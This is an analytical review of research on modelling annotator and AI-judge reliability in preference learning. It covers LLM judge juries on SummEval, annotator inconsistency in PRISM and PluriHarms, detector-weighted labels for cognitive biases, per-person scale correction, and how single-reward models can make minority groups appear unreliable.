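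The average reliability on MultiPref was 0.65, but some annotators scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues found was mainly because those annotators had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the method treated everyone listed first as one person, everyone listed second as another, and so on for six positions. Reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across the positions, so they evidently differ in some systematic way. But the gains on HelpSteer2 aren't evidence that modelling individual people helps.

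### Juries of AI judges

An AI judge can answer every question, so a learner rarely has too little data about any one judge. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of eight small open-weight language models that acted as judges. The main test used SummEval, which contains 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. People had scored the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each judge compared every pair of summaries in both orders, giving 240 comparisons per article for each quality. Averaging the two orders cancels any preference for the summary shown first. An experimenter who knows in advance about an error that all judges share can sometimes design the comparisons to cancel it in this way.

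The model gives each judge its own coefficient β and fits these coefficients together with the quality of the summaries, without human scores. It uses the probability that a judge assigns to each summary being better, rather than a plain choice, so β partly measures confidence. A judge that ranks everything correctly but never assigns a probability above 60% gets a lower β than an equally accurate judge that assigns 99%.

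The table shows how closely each ranking matched the human scores, as a rank correlation multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four qualities.

| Method | Match with human scores |
|---|---|
| Weakest judge alone (Llama-3.2-3B) | 15.7 |
| Best judge alone (Gemma-2-9B) | 50.4 |
| Eight judges, Crowd-BT | 48.4 |
| Eight judges, equal weights | 49.4 |
| Eight judges, each judge's confidence adjusted using human scores | 50.2 |
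| Eight judges, a jointly estimated β for each | 50.5 |

Joint estimation beat equal weighting by 1.1 points and did slightly better than the adjustment that used human scores. On Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies, it raised the average match from 58.5 to 59.8. On SummEval, the jury did worse than its best judge under equal weighting and matched that judge under joint estimation. Matching the best judge is still useful, because without human scores nobody would have known which judge was best.

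The estimated coefficients tracked the judges' internal consistency more closely than their agreement with people. On SummEval, they correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), but only at 0.72 with how well the judge matched the human scores. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently share a bias, such as a preference for longer replies, the method can't distinguish them from a correct majority.

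Xu and colleagues used the same kind of model to rank chatbots. In their simulations, the confidence intervals from equal weighting contained the true scores less often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. Intervals from the model with a coefficient for each judge contained the true scores close to the intended 95% of the time.

With ten AI judges on real Chatbot Arena data, estimating the coefficients raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, ahead of Claude-v1, but their scores, 0.728 and 0.725, are too close to tell which model is better. In another test, the researchers mixed six weak judges with two strong ones, and the rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92. That test is partly circular, because the reference ranking came from the same method applied to the full data.

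Xu and colleagues assume that judges err independently once the model accounts for their coefficients, and leave shared errors to future work. The SummEval results suggest this assumption is poor. If the eight judges had erred independently, a sensibly weighted combination should have clearly beaten the best judge alone, but it gained only 0.1 points. Noise in the human scores may explain the small gain, since it limits how well any ranking can match them. If it doesn't, the most likely explanation is that the judges tend to get the same summaries wrong.

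## 2026: is unreliability a property of the person, the question or the judgement?

Using one β per person assumes that each person is equally reliable on everything. Some of the methods for choosing whom to ask had already relaxed this assumption by letting β vary by subject. Work from 2025 and 2026 raises harder problems. People may score the same reply differently on different days, be biased on one question but not the next, or disagree with the majority because they want something else. A single β per person models all of these as the same kind of noise.

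### The same person, asked twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They searched two data sets for people who contradicted themselves. These were PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, and data from *PluriHarms* (2026), for which 100 annotators in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

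| Data set | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Inconsistent share for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

These figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same reply as well as the same prompt. The 56% is even harder to interpret, because it is close to the rate in a much larger pool of pairs that the researchers matched on the prompt alone. PRISM participants score several chatbots' replies to one prompt, and good and bad replies should get different scores.

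The PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. The annotator had rated that prompt higher in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases.

The stricter tests are more convincing. In 44 PRISM cases, the same person scored the same reply from the same chatbot at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the three PluriHarms pairs that made the same request in different words, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

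Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 PRISM cases into four kinds, each needing a different remedy.

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but has to answer | 25 | The reply to "Hello" | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question |
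| Measurement artefact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Keep it |

The sorting depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so their results can't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

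The Boltzmann model can handle non-attitudes. If someone doesn't care which of two greetings a chatbot uses, the reward gap is zero, and the model gives each greeting a probability of one half whatever the person's β. Constructed preferences are harder to handle because the answer depends on the wording. If the wording sways many people in the same direction, their errors are no longer independent.

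### Does inconsistency belong to the person?

To find out who was inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, they computed

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings.

If someone's ratings have a variance of 900 across random prompts but only 225 across privacy prompts, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the person's ratings vary.

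They then tried to predict 2,216 of these ratios, from 97 annotators, using traits such as age, education, income, politics and religion. None of the traits helped much. Differences between themes accounted for about 51% of the variance that the traits left unexplained, and differences between annotators accounted for 11%. Neither accounted for the rest. They conclude that inconsistency depends on how a person and a topic interact, and is not a stable, predictable trait.

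There is good evidence, at least for this measure, that a questionnaire can't identify inconsistent people, but weaker evidence that inconsistency isn't a stable trait. The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so even a careful annotator gets a high ratio on a theme that mixes mild and serious prompts. This may be why themes matter so much. The ratio also leaves little room for people to differ, because someone answering at random would score about 1 and the intercept of the researchers' model is already 0.87.

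Annotators with higher average ratios tended to rate prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. So the ratio captures something about the person, though it may not be carelessness.

### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their appendix suggests that the effect of filtering is smaller, because the 13.2 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

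To label each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150 prompts. If so, filtering in the usual sense, which keeps only the consistent annotators, would change 17 labels, or 11.3%. They don't report how many labels would change after dropping a random half of the annotators.

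It is also unclear whether filtering removes noise or opinions. Noise could make inconsistent people look permissive, because someone who picks numbers at random averages about 50. But if careful annotators average 70, about two thirds of the ratings from the inconsistent half would have to be random to produce a gap of 13 points. That seems too many, since 71% of ratings on the reworded prompts stayed within 15 points of each other.

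The ratio may favour strict people. An annotator who gives every child-harm prompt 100 has no variance within that theme and looks perfectly consistent. Another who rates the same prompts between 40 and 90, depending on how serious they are, looks less consistent and more permissive. Filtering by consistency would then remove people who think harm comes in degrees. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this filtering, or weighting by consistency, improves a reward model.

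Annotators can also be consistent while interpreting a question differently from one another. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Even if each answers the same way every time, the learner treats answers to three different questions as answers to one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency check can detect this. They suggest interviewing annotators, or testing whether particular questions work differently for different groups.

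### A coefficient for each judgement

Horter and colleagues don't ask who is reliable. They set β̂ for each answer, according to how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced that answer:

β̂ = logistic(k · (θ − D)).

Here D is an AI detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β̂ falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the formula close to an on-off switch.

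| Detector's estimate D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β̂ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The experiment used CogBias, a data set of about 29,000 multiple-choice problems covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each problem to a correct answer and a biased one. They then simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on the resulting labels, then used the learned reward to train Mistral-7B, a language model.

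The table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | β̂ = 1 for every label | β̂ set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β̂, and random ones, did about as badly as β̂ = 1 at the default ratio of three to one. This is because, in the likelihood, a label's influence at a learned gap of zero is proportional to its β̂. With three biased labels and one correct label, the model learns the correct answer only if the correct label has more than three times the β̂ of the others. A fixed value gives every label the same β̂, so it can't meet this condition.

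Horter and colleagues also tested whether β̂ should depend on the question or on the chosen answer, using BRU, a smaller set of 205 problems. When they lowered β̂ for questions that seemed likely to invite a bias, whatever the annotator had chosen, the model gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β̂. When the detector judged only the chosen answer, the model was correct 54.6% of the time. The same arithmetic explains the difference. A coefficient for the question lowers the weight of the people who avoided the trap as much as the weight of those who fell for it, so the majority's answer still wins.

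Setting β̂ for each judgement can make the learner ignore a biased label but can't reverse the label, because the formula keeps β̂ between 0 and 1. If everyone falls for the bias, as almost everyone might with the Linda problem, the learner has no correct labels to learn from.

### Trusting the detector

The method needs a reliable detector instead of reliable annotators. For CogBias, the detector was a small language model that compared the two answers and judged which was more biased. Horter and colleagues tested it on 20 examples with known answers for each bias and reversed its scores for the biases it got backwards. They also used known answers to choose k and θ. After this calibration, the detector was right on 82.2% of validation pairs.

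The detector's errors largely determined which biases the method worked on. For all 21 biases on which the detector was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than after training with β̂ = 1. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that these near-random detectors did no further damage, but training with β̂ = 1 already left the model only about 2% correct, so it could hardly have done worse. On those four biases, the model probably ended up much worse than before training.

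They also added random noise to the detector's scores, cutting its accuracy from 83% to 57%. At every noise level, the detector lowered β̂ more when it correctly flagged a biased label than when it wrongly flagged a correct one, but the ratio of the two reductions fell from 1.84 to 1.12. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates noise, but they didn't train new models on the noisier scores. When biased labels outnumber correct ones by three to one, a ratio just above 1 is unlikely to be enough.

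It is also unclear how much the simulated annotators contributed. Every pair had one correct and one biased answer, so a detector that could identify the biased answer could also identify the correct one. Following the detector would have given the correct answer on 82.2% of the validation pairs, compared with 67.6% for the trained model on the test problems. Horter and colleagues don't compare their method with training on the detector's choices alone.

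This works best where one answer is plainly an error. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system risks paternalism when it overrules what people say they prefer, but defend their method because psychologists have studied these biases for decades. That defence doesn't extend to political or moral questions, where a detector that classified one side's answers as biased would remove those answers from the data.

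### People who use the scale differently

Some apparent disagreement comes from the rating scale. One person's 60 may be another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by giving each person a slope and an offset:

score = slope × predicted reward + offset + error.

The offset captures how generous a person is in general, and the slope how far their scores spread out. An estimate from a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS shrinks each person's slope and offset towards the group average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

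ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is how much people really vary and V is the sampling variance of the person's own estimate. With Raj's figures for PRISM, someone whose six ratings average 20 points above what the reward model predicts gets an offset about 11 points above average. With 50 such ratings, it would be about 18 points above.

Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting ratings held back from the fitting.

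| Correction | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everybody | 25.52 |
| One for each person, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| One for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage cut the error by 8.6% on PRISM and 9.7% on PluriHarms, compared with one correction shared by everybody. The gain on PRISM fell to 5.9% when Raj held back whole conversations instead of single ratings. Shrinkage did worse than the shared correction with around three ratings per person, and became useful from five.

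Most of the gain came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. An offset cancels when the same person compares two replies, and a positive slope doesn't change which reply scores higher. The reward model therefore put 68.3% of pairs in the right order both with and without PEBS. So PEBS matters for learners that use scores directly, but it doesn't show that anyone's comparisons are more or less reliable.

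It does suggest another explanation for the permissive annotators in PluriHarms. Some may simply use lower numbers, in which case a learner could adjust their offsets and keep their ratings. But someone who rates everything 10 points lower may instead think that these prompts do less harm. Raj attributes the differences in slope on PRISM mainly to people's values rather than rating noise, but didn't make the same check on PluriHarms.

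Like Ghafouri and colleagues, Raj found that demographic groups were a poor substitute for data about the person. Of the six traits tested, only gender had a clear effect on the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants. Shrinkage is strongest for people with few ratings, and if many of these people belong to a minority, it pulls that minority towards the majority's view. Raj recommends checking for this.

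### How a minority comes to look unreliable

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators want a household robot to protect the rug, and 40 want it to save time. Everyone is careful, with a true β of 2, and every question has a reward gap of 1. All 100 want the same thing on some questions, such as whether to avoid the cat, but the two groups want opposite things on others.

A learner that assumes everyone has the same reward tends to learn the majority's, and then estimates each person's β from how often they agree with it. Someone in the minority agrees with it 88% of the time on questions where the two groups agree, but only 12% of the time on questions where they disagree.

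| Share of contested questions | Minority member's agreement with the learned reward | Estimated β̂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The 40 people in the minority make no more mistakes than anyone else, but when a quarter of the questions are contested, they have the weight of 16. When half are contested, the learner gives their answers no weight, as it would a spammer's, even on questions about the cat. When more than half are contested, a learner that allows negative coefficients reverses their votes, so they count as extra support for protecting the rug.

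Equal weights avoid this double penalty, but they don't make the single-reward model right. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that one Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several. Suppose half a household values three routes at 0, 3 and 6, while the other half has no preference. Across the household, 73% of answers favour the second route over the first, 73% favour the third over the second, and 75% favour the third over the first. A single Bradley–Terry model that fitted the first two percentages would predict that 88% favour the third route over the first.

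A poor fit of this kind shows that there is a mixture, but not what it consists of. The percentages would be the same if the second half of the household did care about the route but clicked at random.

With mixed groups and plenty of data, a single-reward model ranks options by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size judge summaries.

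| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so the single-reward model ranks it first.

The ranking also depends on which options the annotators saw. Using survey data from the Pew Research Center, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups on 1,519 questions. Changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking on 306 of those questions, and the top choice on 136.

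Even the amount of noise can change the winner. In another example, two equally large groups value three replies, one at 6, 1 and 4 and the other at 3, 9 and 4. If everyone has a β of 1 and all pairs are equally common, the first reply has the highest Borda count. If everyone has a β of 0.5, the second does. This happens even with unlimited data, whereas the ranking would stay the same if everyone shared one reward.

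### What could tell error from different values

Anonymous answers can't show whether unreliability is a property of the person, the question or the judgement. If 60% of answers favour A over B, everyone may choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always choose A while the rest always choose B. Shirali and colleagues prove that a learner can't recover the ranking of options by average reward without knowing who gave which answer. They also prove that, without this information, standard estimation methods can't recover how much the reward gap between two options varies from person to person.

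Knowing that two answers came from the same person makes a difference. If the 60% is noise within each person, people asked twice will choose A both times in 36% of cases. If it reflects two groups with firm preferences, they will do so in 60%. In general, the variance of people's chances of choosing A is

P(A both times) − P(A)²,

which is 0 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Shirali and colleagues use this quantity to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, and so correct the training of a language model.

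*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, reports the related result that pairwise answers can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more replies are needed. Much like a repeated question, a ranking helps because it links several comparisons to one person.

Repeated questions also measure care in a way that doesn't depend on agreeing with the majority. The table extends the rug example, with half the questions contested. The person in the last row misreads the task but is otherwise as careful as the others.

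| Annotator | Agrees with the majority's reward | Agrees with their own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, in the majority | 88% | 79% |
| Careful, in the minority | 50% | 79% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left-hand option, with the sides swapped the second time | 50% | 0% |
| Misreads half the questions, the same way each time | 50% | 79% |

Unlike the first column, the second separates the minority from the random clickers. It doesn't separate the minority from people who misread the task or show the same bias every time. To tell these groups apart, the experimenter has to reword questions, interview people or find questions with known answers.

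Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's questions, and at least 15 to 20 per person, with at least 20 other questions in between so that people don't answer from memory. Twenty repeats would usually identify someone who clicks at random, but the standard error is around 10 percentage points, too large to distinguish a β of 1 from a β of 2 with much confidence. Repeating 5% of the questions would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

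It also makes sense to keep a weight for each person. Random clicks don't reflect anyone's values, so ignoring them excludes nobody's point of view, and the earlier tests with artificial spammers showed that personal coefficients can protect a ranking from them. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inattention doesn't explain every inconsistency, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Those other problems should be modelled too, but random clickers still shouldn't get full weight. The danger in the rug example came from measuring reliability by agreement with one shared reward. A learner could instead use repeated questions to estimate how carefully each person answers, and let the reward differ between groups or people. *PluriHarms* supports letting the reward differ, because predictions tailored to each annotator were significantly more accurate than predictions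 of the consensus.

The learner would still have to decide what to do with several rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as an open question whose possible answers include an average, a subgroup's reward, a personal reward and a robust compromise. Shirali and colleagues choose the average across people, but say the choice is ultimately social and political.

Even an average depends on β. Shirali and colleagues fix the noise level at the same value for everyone, so people who choose more consistently get larger estimated rewards. Suppose two people care equally about the rug, but one answers with a β of 2 and the other with a β of 1. The method would estimate the first person's reward as twice as large, and that person would count double in the average.
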